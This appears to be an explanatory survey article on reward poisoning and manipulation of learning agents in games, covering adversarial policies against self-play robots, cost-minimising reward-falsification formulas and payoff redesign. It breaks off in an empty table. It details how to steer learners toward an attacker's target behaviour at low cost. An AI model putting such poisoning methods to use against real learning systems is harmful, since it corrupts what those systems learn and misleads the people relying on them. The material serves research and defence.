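# Reward poisoning in zero-sum games and the manipulation of learners in general-sum games

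## What do reward poisoning and manipulation through play mean, and what makes a game zero-sum?

Reward poisoning is an attack in which an outsider falsifies the rewards an agent learns from, so that the agent adopts behaviour the outsider wants. In manipulation through play, the manipulator is a player in the game who leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged and chooses moves to influence what the agent learns. How much either kind of manipulator can achieve depends partly on the game, particularly on whether it is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

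A learner here is any agent that adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives. Businesses already use learners to bid in ad auctions, set prices and allocate computing resources, according to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), which adds that these learners often face a forward-looking planner rather than another learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) calls that planner the optimizer, a player who knows how the learner learns and chooses moves to profit from it. An attacker is an outsider who tampers with rewards or data, and "manipulator" covers both optimizers and attackers.

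### Two payoff tables

The simplest kind of game can be written as a table. One player picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column, and the chosen cell gives the two payoffs, with the row player's first. When one player manipulates the other, we call the row player the optimizer and the column player the learner.

In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

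| Matching pennies | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A penalty kick has the same structure: the kicker chooses a side, the goalkeeper dives, and exactly one of them benefits (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026, *Noise Shapes the Surplus*).

The second example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates with the other or defects.

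| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs add up to 0 in every cell, as they do in matching pennies. If they add up to some other fixed number, the game is constant-sum, which for most purposes is equivalent. Adding 1 to every payoff in matching pennies makes each cell sum to 2 but gives neither player a reason to play differently. The cells of the prisoner's dilemma sum to 6, 5, 5 and 2, so it is a general-sum game. The prisoners are rivals, since each gains by betraying the other, but both prefer the cell where each gets 3 to the cell where each gets 1. In a zero-sum game, no cell is better for both players than another.

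### Equilibrium, value and commitment

Players can randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability, such as showing heads half the time. Its payoff is the average over the cells it leads to, weighted by their probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, mixed or not, from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches to defection goes from 3 to 5. No single cell of matching pennies is an equilibrium, because the loser would win by switching. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, so heads and tails each earn an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

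That 0 is also the value of the game, meaning the payoff per round that each player in a two-player zero-sum game can guarantee itself. If the row player shows heads with probability *p*, it earns 2*p* − 1 on average against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. One of these is negative unless *p* = ½, so showing heads half the time gives the best guarantee. The prisoner's dilemma has no value in this sense. Each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, but these guarantees add up to only 2, while the players could earn 6 in total.

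An action is dominated if some other action, or some mixture of actions, does better whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is dominated by defection, which earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. Matching pennies has no dominated action, because heads and tails are each the better choice against one of the opponent's two actions.

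Suppose one player, the leader, publicly commits to a mixed strategy, and the other, the follower, then plays a best response, breaking ties in the leader's favor. The most the leader can get this way is its Stackelberg value. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the leader commits to cooperating with probability *p*, the follower earns 3*p* by cooperating and 1 + 4*p* by defecting. The follower therefore defects and the leader gets 1 − *p*, so the best commitment is *p* = 0 and the Stackelberg value is 1. In matching pennies, the Stackelberg value is 0. Deng and colleagues note that, by the minimax theorem, the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary value in every zero-sum game.

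Commitment doesn't help the leader in either running example, but it does in many general-sum games. Suppose Up gives the leader 1 against Left and 3 against Right, while Down gives 0 and 2. The follower gets 1 for playing Left against Up or Right against Down, and 0 otherwise. Up dominates Down, so without commitment the players choose Up and Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. Committing to an even mixture of Up and Down is better still, because Right remains a best response and the leader then averages ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.

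### How a learner learns

Regret measures how well a learner has done without assuming anything about its opponent. It is the total reward the best single action would have earned in hindsight, minus the reward the learner collected. Suppose that over four rounds of matching pennies the row player shows heads, heads, heads, tails, and the column player shows heads, tails, heads, tails. The column player wins only the second round and finishes with −2. The best single action was tails, which would have earned 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 if played every round, so the column player's regret is 2 − (−2) = 4, or 1 per round.

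The benchmark holds the opponent's moves fixed, although the opponent might have answered a different column player with different moves. Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) point out in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* that this makes regret "not fully counterfactual". A learner can therefore have low regret and still be worse off than it would have been against an opponent with nothing to gain by steering it.

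A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero against every sequence of opposing moves. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that no deterministic rule achieves this. Someone who can predict the learner's next action can set its payoff to 0 and the payoff of every other action to 1, and the learner's regret is then at least ½ per round. In matching pennies, for example, a predictable column player loses every round. The standard method, exponential weights (also called multiplicative weights), avoids this problem by choosing at random, giving each action a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward so far. With a well-chosen learning rate, its expected regret per round is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*), where *k* is the number of actions, *n* the number of rounds and *h* the top of a payoff scale that starts at 0. For the prisoner's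 dilemma over 10,000 rounds, with *k* = 2 and *h* = 5, this bound is about 0.08.

Exponential weights is also mean-based, meaning it almost always plays the action with the highest total reward so far. Deng and colleagues call a learner γ-mean-based over *T* rounds if it gives a probability of at most γ to any action whose total trails another's by more than γ*T*, and mean-based if γ goes to zero as *T* grows. Suppose the column player is a γ-mean-based learner in 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, with γ = 0.05. If the row player has shown heads in 70 of the first 100 rounds, always playing tails would have earned column 70 − 30 = 40 so far, and always playing heads would have earned −40. The gap of 80 exceeds γ*T* = 50, so column shows heads next with a probability of at most 5%, which an optimizer can work out as easily as the learner can.

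Swap regret is a stricter test that measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing each of its actions, wherever it played that action, with another. In the four rounds above, column could have gained 4 by turning its two losing heads into tails, and no change to its tails would have helped, so swap regret is also 4. Deng and colleagues prove that with only two actions a no-regret learner is also a no-swap-regret learner, so the running examples cannot separate the two. Rock-paper-scissors can show the difference. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent plays rock and then paper while the learner plays rock and then scissors. The learner earns 0 + 1 = 1. The best single action, paper, would also have earned 1 + 0 = 1, so regret is zero. Had the learner replaced its rock with paper and kept its scissors, it would have earned 2, so its swap regret is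 1.

When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in matching pennies means half heads and half tails. In a general-sum game, it approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium called a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution of play from which neither player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. Both results are about average play. In an example from Hartline, two players who keep best-responding to each other's last move cycle through six pairs of actions forever, although their average play settles down.

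When a learner faces an optimizer instead of another learner, the useful concept is non-manipulability. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) call a learning algorithm non-manipulable if an optimizer, whatever its own payoffs, gains nothing in the long run by adapting its moves over time instead of playing one fixed mixed strategy. They work with the algorithm's menu, the set of long-run distributions of joint play that an optimizer can bring about against it. The menu of an algorithm that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma contains only mixtures of cooperate–defect and defect–defect. These pay the optimizer between 0 and 1, and it gets 1 by defecting every time. Under Hartline's criterion, an algorithm is instead manipulable if, in some game, the optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by a margin that does not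 vanish.

### Changing the rewards or choosing the moves

Suppose somebody wants the column player of matching pennies to show heads. An attacker with access to column's records can change them. If column has shown heads 50 times and lost 25 of those rounds, the attacker changes the 25 entries of −1 to +1, so that heads appears never to have lost. The attack cost, which is the total size of the changes, is 25 × 2 = 50. The row player, who has no access to the records, can instead show tails for a while. Column then learns from genuine rewards, winning 1 each time it shows heads, and row loses 1 each time.

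Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker, which is not one of the agents, edits the rewards in a fixed dataset before the agents train on it, and looks for the smallest edit that makes every agent adopt the attacker's target policy. They contrast this with earlier work in which the attacker controls a player. One example is *Adversarial Policies*, in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat simulated robots without letting them directly change what the robots observed, just as a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels. The robots had finished training and followed a fixed policy, so the opponents exploited what the robots had already learned but did not influence their learning. This work is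 therefore related to manipulation through play but falls outside the strict sense of the term, which requires a victim that is still learning.

The game redesign of Ma and colleagues is also a borderline case, this time of reward poisoning. An outside designer alters the payoffs before each round, and the players receive the altered payoffs, so the rewards are not false. Ma and colleagues still class the malicious version as an extension of reward poisoning. That seems right for a comparison of channels, because the designer acts on the learners' rewards and has no move in the game.

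Reward poisoning and manipulation through play are both possible in zero-sum and general-sum games, and researchers have studied all four combinations. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies poisoning in zero-sum games. A Markov game has changing states, and the players' joint action determines both the payoffs and the next state. The works on the other three combinations appear above.

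| | Zero-sum game | General-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| **Falsified rewards** | Wu and colleagues (2023): an outsider edits the data of two opposed learners so that a false Nash equilibrium looks real | Wu and colleagues (2022): an outsider edits the rewards of several learners so that each one's target policy looks dominant |
| **Play** | Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis: an optimizer earns a surplus, a total payoff above the value of the game, from a learner with noisy information | Deng and colleagues: in some games an optimizer earns more than its Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner |

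A poisoning result from the left-hand column and a result about play from the right-hand column differ in both the payoffs and the method of manipulation, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of the payoffs alone.

### Zero-sum between whom?

The table's column headings refer to a different pair of parties in each of its two rows. An optimizer is one of the players, so in a zero-sum game its gain is the learner's loss by definition. An attacker is not a player, so it has no row or column in the payoff table, and the payoffs don't determine its goal.

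In the 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues, the zero-sum game is between the attacker's two victims. The dataset records rewards in pairs, *r* for one learner and −*r* for the other, and the attacker's target can be any pair of pure strategies. If the game is matching pennies and the target is heads for both, a successful attack makes the row player win 1 every round and the column player lose 1. The attacker has then helped one victim and harmed the other. It could not be the strict opponent of both, because their payoffs always sum to zero.

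Elsewhere, "zero-sum" describes the attacker's goal with respect to the victim. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) considers two agents whose relationship may be cooperative, competitive or mixed. An attacker takes full or partial control of one agent and uses it to minimize the other's return. The paper models attacker and victim as players of a zero-sum game "regardless of the initial relationship between the two agents". In the prisoner's dilemma, which is originally a general-sum game, this means replacing the row player's payoffs with the negatives of column's, which gives −3 and −5 in the top row and 0 and −1 in the bottom row. An attacker in control of the row player would defect, column's best reply would also be to defect, and the new game has a value of −1 to the attacker.

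An attacker does not have to want to harm the victim. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker has its own reward function. It commonly wants to minimise the victim's reward, but it may instead want the victim to behave in a specified way, which can benefit the victim. For example, someone who forged the rewards of two prisoners until both cooperated would deceive them both but raise each prisoner's true payoff from 1 to 3.

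## Why are attacks on learners so often studied in zero-sum games?

Zero-sum games dominate only the branch of this research on adversarial policies, in which researchers train an opponent to beat one particular agent. Work on reward poisoning began without games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) attacked bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options ("arms") whose average rewards they don't know. The attacker intercepts each reward on its way to the learner and can lower it when the learner has picked any arm other than the one the attacker wants chosen. In their examples, the attacker wants a news site to show a particular article to certain readers, or a clinical trial to assign most patients to a particular treatment. The attack usually harms the learner, but that isn't the attacker's goal. If the promoted treatment is almost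 as good as the best one, the attacker can succeed completely while the learner loses almost nothing.

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) still studies attacks on a single bandit learner. An attack succeeds if the learner picks the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds and the attack cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This definition does not depend on the learner's losses. Early attacks on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and reward, had no opposing player either. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) altered what trained agents saw in four Atari games.

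Among games with several learners, poisoning was studied first in general-sum games. Wu and colleagues published their attack on general-sum games in 2022 and their method for faking a zero-sum equilibrium a year later. When they wrote the second paper, the only earlier work they knew of on poisoning the recorded rewards of several learners was their own. One exception is *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023), which studies how to change a game's payoffs to produce a chosen equilibrium and leaves general-sum games for later.

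Some poisoning research looks zero-sum only because the attacker wants the learner to do badly. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lei and Zhu, 2022) studies a single learner that trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones. The attacker rescales the rewards, within limits, to make the learner perform as badly as possible later on, but the tasks themselves don't create this conflict.

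### Why researchers choose zero-sum games

Researchers who study adversarial policies choose zero-sum games deliberately. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, chose them for their "clear competitive setup and obvious adversarial goals". The adversary's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so nobody has to define the adversary's goal separately. They altered both of their test games to make them zero-sum. In Laser Tag, where two agents score points by hitting each other with a light beam, they also took a point from the agent that was hit. In Simple Push, where one agent tries to find a target whose location only the other knows, they replaced the defender's reward with the negative of the aggressor's.

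A zero-sum game also has a single value against which to measure damage. Suppose the column player in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time. A row player who notices can always show heads and earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. The game's value is 0, so the column player loses 0.2 more per round than necessary. According to AIhub's *physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), no adversary could exploit a victim that played a Nash equilibrium.

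The same measurement is hard to interpret in the prisoner's dilemma. If the row player switches from cooperation to defection, the column player's payoff falls from 3 to at most 1 even if column responds perfectly, so the fall doesn't show that column has learned badly. Gleave and colleagues left out driving for this kind of reason. They regard it as a collaborative game, in which even the best possible driver may be exploitable. They wanted to find faults in trained agents, and an attack that works on a faultless agent does little to reveal them. In an interview, Gleave told Filan (2020) that worst-case testing was a large part of his motivation, and that people were wrong to think the work was only about security.

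A successful attack on a victim trained in a zero-sum game should also be more impressive. Many such victims learn by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of themselves that are trying to beat them. Czempin and Gleave therefore expect these victims to be harder to exploit than agents trained in games with shared gains, which may have learned to cooperate in ways that an adversary can abuse. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it because both games are zero-sum.

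Convenience also played some part. Gleave told Filan that his team attacked robots trained at OpenAI, an AI company, so that nobody could blame the results on the team's own training. Ease of computation explains less, because Wu and colleagues had already used a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, for general-sum games before they used one to find attacks on zero-sum games that need only small changes to the rewards.

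### The robots that lost to a heap on the floor

Gleave and colleagues attacked victims that had trained by self-play for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. They froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as long. The adversary couldn't inspect the victim's neural network. It learned from a reward at the end of each game, positive if it won and negative if it lost or tied.

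In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid robot tries to run past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over. A blocker that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to make the runner fall.

To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid its position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games. But it beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner saw, without physically blocking it.

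The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues took this as evidence that an adversary needs many visible joints to confuse its victim, although Gleave acknowledged to Filan that four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

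Because the game was zero-sum, the researchers could conclude from these wins that the victim and its training partner had not reached a Nash equilibrium. Retraining didn't bring the runner to an equilibrium either. Further training against the adversary cut its win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary trained the same way won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, by lying down and tripping the runner.

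Czempin and Gleave found the same weakness in simpler games, though less reliably. In Laser Tag, adversaries needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to outperform victims that had trained for 25 million, but some victims resisted the attack. In Simple Push, the attack failed until the researchers added a channel for the agents to exchange meaningless signals. Competitive training therefore left some agents exploitable, to a degree that depended on what they could observe from an opponent.

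### Rewards that don't quite cancel

An adversary that maximises its own reward also minimises the victim's, but only if the two rewards sum to zero. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, pointed out that in most real two-player games they don't. Designers often give both players the same reward or penalty for a draw. They also add intermediate rewards, such as for correct movements, which an adversary can collect without hurting its opponent. Gleave and colleagues had trained their adversaries on the adversary's reward alone, so their method was not guaranteed to harm the victim in such a game.

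Guo and colleagues trained the adversary to maximise the difference between its own expected reward and the victim's. The adversary therefore also needed to know the victim's reward at each step, which they argued players can usually infer from the score and other statistics. They designed the training so that, in theory, no update would reduce this difference. In StarCraft II, a strategy video game with many intermediate rewards, their adversary won 98% of games, against 31% for the earlier method. The improvement was smaller in the robot games, where one side's gain was closer to the other's loss.

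In the sumo game with four-legged robots, neither method won often, but the new adversary learned to force a draw by throwing itself out of the ring before touching its opponent. It won or drew about 88% of games, mostly through draws.

A StarCraft agent retrained against the new adversary avoided defeat in 89% of its games against that adversary and 99% against the older one. An agent retrained against the older adversary avoided defeat in only 4% of its games against the new one. Researchers can badly overestimate how robust an agent is if they test it with an objective that doesn't fit the game's rewards.

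Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical advantage in a strictly zero-sum game. If the adversary expects *V*, the victim expects −*V*, and the difference is 2*V*, which is largest exactly when *V* is. Even with their change, the adversary still aims to make the victim do badly, and all five of their games are contests. Games in which the players need each other raise a different problem.

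### Sabotage in cooperative games

An adversary that shares its victim's reward can minimise that reward by refusing to do anything useful. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage, because the training objective leads an agent to act against its own interests in the underlying game. One of the paper's test games shows how this happens even when the players' interests only partly agree. In this game, the victim picks the row and the adversary picks the column.

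| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

An adversary that cares only about hurting the victim plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn. The adversary also gets −1. E is dominated, so an adversary pursuing its own payoff would not choose it.

Lauffer and colleagues therefore add a rationality condition, which requires the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy that its partner could play. C is the best reply to A and D is the best reply to B, so both are allowed. E is never a best reply, so it is excluded. The adversary can still hurt the victim by playing D against A, which gives the victim 0, but now the victim can do better by switching to B. In their experiment, the adversary settled on an even mixture of C and D. Against that mixture, A and B each earn the victim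 an average of 1.5, the most it can guarantee itself once E is excluded.

Checking the condition directly is hard in a large game, so Lauffer and colleagues enforce it through training. Each adversary practises with a helper agent in a separate copy of the game, where it learns only to maximise its own reward. The helper acts so that what the adversary learns there will hurt the victim in the real game. To do this, it calculates how its own moves will change the adversary's next learning steps, a technique known as opponent shaping. The helper thus manipulates the adversary's learning through play, without changing the adversary's rewards. The researchers discard the helpers after training.

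Requiring the adversary to be rational changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because whatever hurts the victim most is also the adversary's best response. Earlier researchers studied games in which an adversary can't hurt the victim at its own expense, so they could ignore this kind of self-sabotage.

The difference was large in a version of STORM, a game in which two agents collect coins and score when they meet with matching colours. The ordinary attack reduced every victim's reward to 0, because the adversary collected no coins, and so it revealed nothing about which victims were robust. Ordinary adversarial training also failed, leaving its victim with 0 by the end of training. With the rationality condition, Lauffer and colleagues could tell the victims apart:

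| Training method | Reward in training | Reward under a rational attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Rational adversarial training | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Rational training based on regret | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The attack in the last column searches for partners with whom another agent does well and the victim does badly. A simpler rational attack, which only minimised the victim's reward, left the self-play agent with 0.96 and so failed to expose that agent's weakness. The rationality condition removes useless attacks but doesn't ensure that the search finds useful ones.

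In Overcooked, where two cooks prepare meals together in a small kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent had learned to expect both cooks to move around each other clockwise, which works with a partner who shares that convention, but the adversary moved anticlockwise. The result supports Czempin and Gleave's expectation that agents from cooperative games are easy to exploit. Lauffer and colleagues attribute the weakness to self-play training, which in a cooperative game avoids exposing a partner's weaknesses because doing so would reduce both players' reward.

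The method made one of the algorithms that Lauffer and colleagues extended about three times slower, and they have no proof that it always arrives at rational behaviour. Their larger test games are also all cooperative, so their evidence about mixed motives comes from small payoff tables. One of these is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. The rationality condition makes no difference there, because it rules out pointless harm but still allows threats. An adversary that always drives straight on is giving the best response to a driver who swerves, and the victim can do no better than swerve and take a payoff of −1.

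### What the habit leaves out

One argument against concentrating on zero-sum games is that some of the applications that motivate the research are not zero-sum. Gleave and colleagues introduced their work with driving, negotiation and automated trading, then left driving out because it is collaborative. Two drivers compete for a gap in traffic, but both want to avoid a crash. Czempin and Gleave describe how Kuutti and colleagues studied driving by training adversarial vehicles to cause collisions. They found that driving agents were vulnerable even when the adversary could cause only collisions that the victim could have prevented. This restriction is similar to the rationality condition because it excludes attacks from which the victim could learn nothing.

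Outside zero-sum games, a manipulator may also want something other than the victim's loss. In the commitment example from the previous section, the players normally choose Up and Left and get 1 each. Suppose the row player is an optimizer and keeps playing Down, so the learner eventually switches to Right. The optimizer's payoff rises to 2, while the learner still gets 1. The optimizer has profited by changing the learner's behavior, but a researcher who measured only the learner's loss would find no lasting damage. An adversary that wanted to harm the learner would instead mix Up and Down evenly to hold its payoff to ½.

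By treating the other player as an enemy, a learner can still find out what payoff it can guarantee itself, whatever that player wants. But securing that guarantee can mean giving up a better outcome. A learner that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, loses any chance of mutual cooperation. Similarly, Czempin and Gleave note that the best driving policy against hostile vehicles might do poorly in ordinary traffic. To avoid this problem, Kuutti and colleagues penalised their driving agents for straying too far from the way they had driven before.

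## What can an attacker achieve by rewriting a learner's rewards?

In both zero-sum and general-sum games, an attacker who can change rewards freely can make a no-regret learner follow a target behaviour in almost every round, while the average change to the rewards per round shrinks towards zero. The attack is harder when the false rewards must stay within a fixed range and each action affects what the learner can earn later, or when the learner infers the reward of one action from the rewards of others.

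### The cheapest falsification that works

*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker must choose false rewards that make the target behaviour the best one by at least a margin ε, without changing the rewards for that behaviour. It tries to minimise the largest change to any other reward.

For example, an attacker might want a bandit learner to choose the second of three arms, whose average rewards are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. To make the second arm look best by a margin of 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.4 from each of the first arm's rewards, which lowers its average to 0.4. The third arm needs no change. Each time the learner picks another arm, it now receives at least 0.1 less on average than it would have from the second. If its regret over *T* rounds is at most √*T*, which is 100 over 10,000 rounds,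 it can pick other arms at most 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 times. The attacker then changes the rewards by at most 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 in total, or 0.04 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit is 4,000, or 0.004 per round.

The attacker could instead add 0.4 to the target arm's rewards to achieve the same margin. But it would then have to change the reward by 0.4 in nearly every round, for a total of roughly 400,000 over a million rounds, which is why the standard problem leaves the target's rewards unchanged. Attacking a better learner also requires less total change, because it stops choosing the other arms sooner.

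This way of measuring an attack suits a learner that receives one reward at a time. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) also considers a planner that computes its policy from a finished table of rewards. The attacker changes that table once, so the attack is measured by the size of the changes across the table, however long the planner then acts on it.

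When actions affect which state comes next, the attacker also has to account for later rewards. The 2021 paper gives an exact formula for the smallest sufficient change. For a non-target action *a* in state *s*, the attacker lowers the reward by *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*) + ε/μ, or leaves it unchanged if that number is negative. *V*(*s*) is the total reward the learner can expect from *s* onwards if it follows the target policy, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes *a* once and then follows the target policy. μ measures how often the learner would be in *s* if it always chose *a* there. Dividing ε by μ makes the change larger in rarely visited states, where choosing *a* would otherwise hardly affect the learner's total.

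To use this formula, the attacker has to know the true rewards and how the state changes. If it doesn't, it can learn them from the first learners it attacks. In the 2021 attack, a sequence of learners faces the same task, and the attacker gives the early ones random rewards of 0 or 1, whatever they do. No action looks better than another, so they keep trying all of them while the attacker records the results. It then picks false rewards that would work in every environment consistent with its records.

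Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a less demanding attack on a single learner. The attacker estimates only the rewards, then lowers those for non-target actions enough that the target action looks better even in the worst case for the states that follow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total amount of tampering over *T* episodes grows as √*T*, but some false rewards may have to lie far below any real one.

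Rangi and colleagues also argue that no attack can succeed against every good learner if its total changes to the rewards grow more slowly than √*T*. They point to an algorithm whose true regret stays within about √*T* + *C*² when the attacker's changes add up to *C*. If *C* grows more slowly than √*T*, this bound grows more slowly than *T*, so the learner can't be following an inferior policy in nearly every episode. An attacker may still be able to mislead a less robust learner with smaller total changes.

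### Redesigning a game for several learners

Ma and colleagues apply the same idea to all the players of a repeated game at once. Their designer alters the payoffs before each round, and it knows the true payoffs and how fast the players' regret grows. Each player sees only its own payoff. Only changes to the payoffs for the combination of actions the players choose in that round count toward the designer's total, so it can heavily alter the payoffs for other combinations and add little to that total if the players rarely choose them.

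The design keeps the payoffs in the target cell and uses them as the baseline for all the other cells. In those cells, Ma and colleagues' formula transfers payoff between players. Each player who departs from the target loses ρ/*M* to each player who keeps to it, where *M* is the number of players and ρ is a margin parameter that the designer chooses. A player who switches to its target action stops losing these amounts and instead receives them from any players who still depart. The switch raises its payoff by (1 − 1/*M*)ρ whatever the others do, so the target action dominates every other action.

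Suppose the target in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation and ρ = 2. The baseline is 3 for each player and the fine is 1. If only one player defects, it gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the cooperator gets 3 + 1 = 4. If both defect, neither collects a fine and both get 3.

| False payoffs | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Against a cooperator, cooperation now earns 3 and defection earns 2. Against a defector, cooperation earns 4 and defection earns 3. Cooperation always earns 1 more, so each player's regret equals the number of times it has defected. If each player's expected regret is at most *R*, the players miss the target in at most 2*R* rounds on average. The attacker's cost in a missed round is at most 7, which occurs when one player defects and the attacker changes the cooperator's reward from 0 to 4 and the defector's from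 5 to 2. The expected total cost is therefore at most 14*R*.

Ma and colleagues use learners that run EXP3.P, a version of exponential weights for players who see only the payoff of the action they took. For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 5, the regret bound they quote is about 39√*T* over *T* rounds. This guarantees mutual cooperation in only about 22% of 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, it guarantees cooperation in at least 92%, at a cost to the attacker of no more than about 0.54 per round, and both figures keep improving as *T* grows. In general, the total cost and the number of rounds in which the learners miss the attacker's target both grow no faster than √*T*.

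Ma and colleagues simulated the attack on four games, averaging five trials for each, and it worked faster than these bounds suggest. Their prisoner's dilemma had slightly different payoffs from the one above. The costs depend on each game's payoff scale, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Game and target | Target rounds, *T* = 10,000 | Target rounds, *T* = 10 million | Cost per round, from shorter to longer run |
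|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: both cooperate | 85% | 99% | 0.71 to 0.03 |
| Volunteer's dilemma: all three players volunteer | 60% | 98% | 0.98 to 0.05 |
| Shared pasture: two farmers graze 10 sheep each | 41% | 98% | 9.4 to 0.5 |
| Rock-paper-scissors: row plays rock, column plays paper | 34% | 88% | 1.7 to 0.40 |

The false payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma add up to 6 in every cell, so the attacker has turned a general-sum game into a constant-sum one. This would happen with any payoffs, because fines only move payoff between players, which gives every cell the same sum as the target cell. For the same reason, a zero-sum game stays zero-sum, and players who compared their payoffs would see nothing odd in the totals.

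The attack doesn't require the altered game to be constant-sum, however. The attacker can make fewer changes by altering a payoff only where the true one doesn't already favour the target by enough. Mutual defection then keeps its true payoffs of 1 each. The payoffs in the four cells sum to 6, 6, 6 and 2, so the game is general-sum again, but cooperation still dominates. The learners respond to the payoffs they are shown, and the attacker chooses whether those are constant-sum.

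A well-meaning designer can use the same method. Ma and colleagues mention taxes and subsidies that would persuade people to volunteer. Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced an older, benevolent version, k-implementation, in 2004. An interested party wants the players to reach a certain outcome and can influence them only by promising extra payments that depend on what they all do. *k* is the total it has to pay if they comply. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gives up 2 by not defecting, so the party must pay each player 2 every time they play, and *k* = 4. The poisoner pays nothing for mutual cooperation because it can also take payoff away from defectors. But in k-implementation the promised payments are public and real, so players who understand them can respond at once without learning.

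### Targets at the edge of the payoff range

The basic design requires each target payoff to be at least ρ above the lowest payoff in the game and at least ρ below the highest, which is why ρ could not exceed 2 in the example. Suppose the attacker instead wants the row player to defect and the column player to cooperate, where the true payoffs are 5 and 0. To make cooperation dominant for column without changing this cell, the attacker would have to set column's payoff for defecting against a defector below 0. No true payoff is negative, so this could reveal the attack. In matching pennies, every cell has this problem because one player always gets the lowest possible payoff.

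Ma and colleagues solve it by falsifying the target cell a little, and less and less as time goes on. They start from a game in which the target cell has payoffs inside the range, such as 2.5 for each player, and add the usual fines. In each later round, the false payoffs are a weighted average of this starting game and a game that pays 5 and 0 in every cell. For EXP3.P, the best weight on the starting game in round *t* is *t*^(−1/4), which is 1 in the first round and 0.1 in round 10,000. With ρ = 2, this gives:

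| Row, column | True payoffs | Round 1 | Round 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
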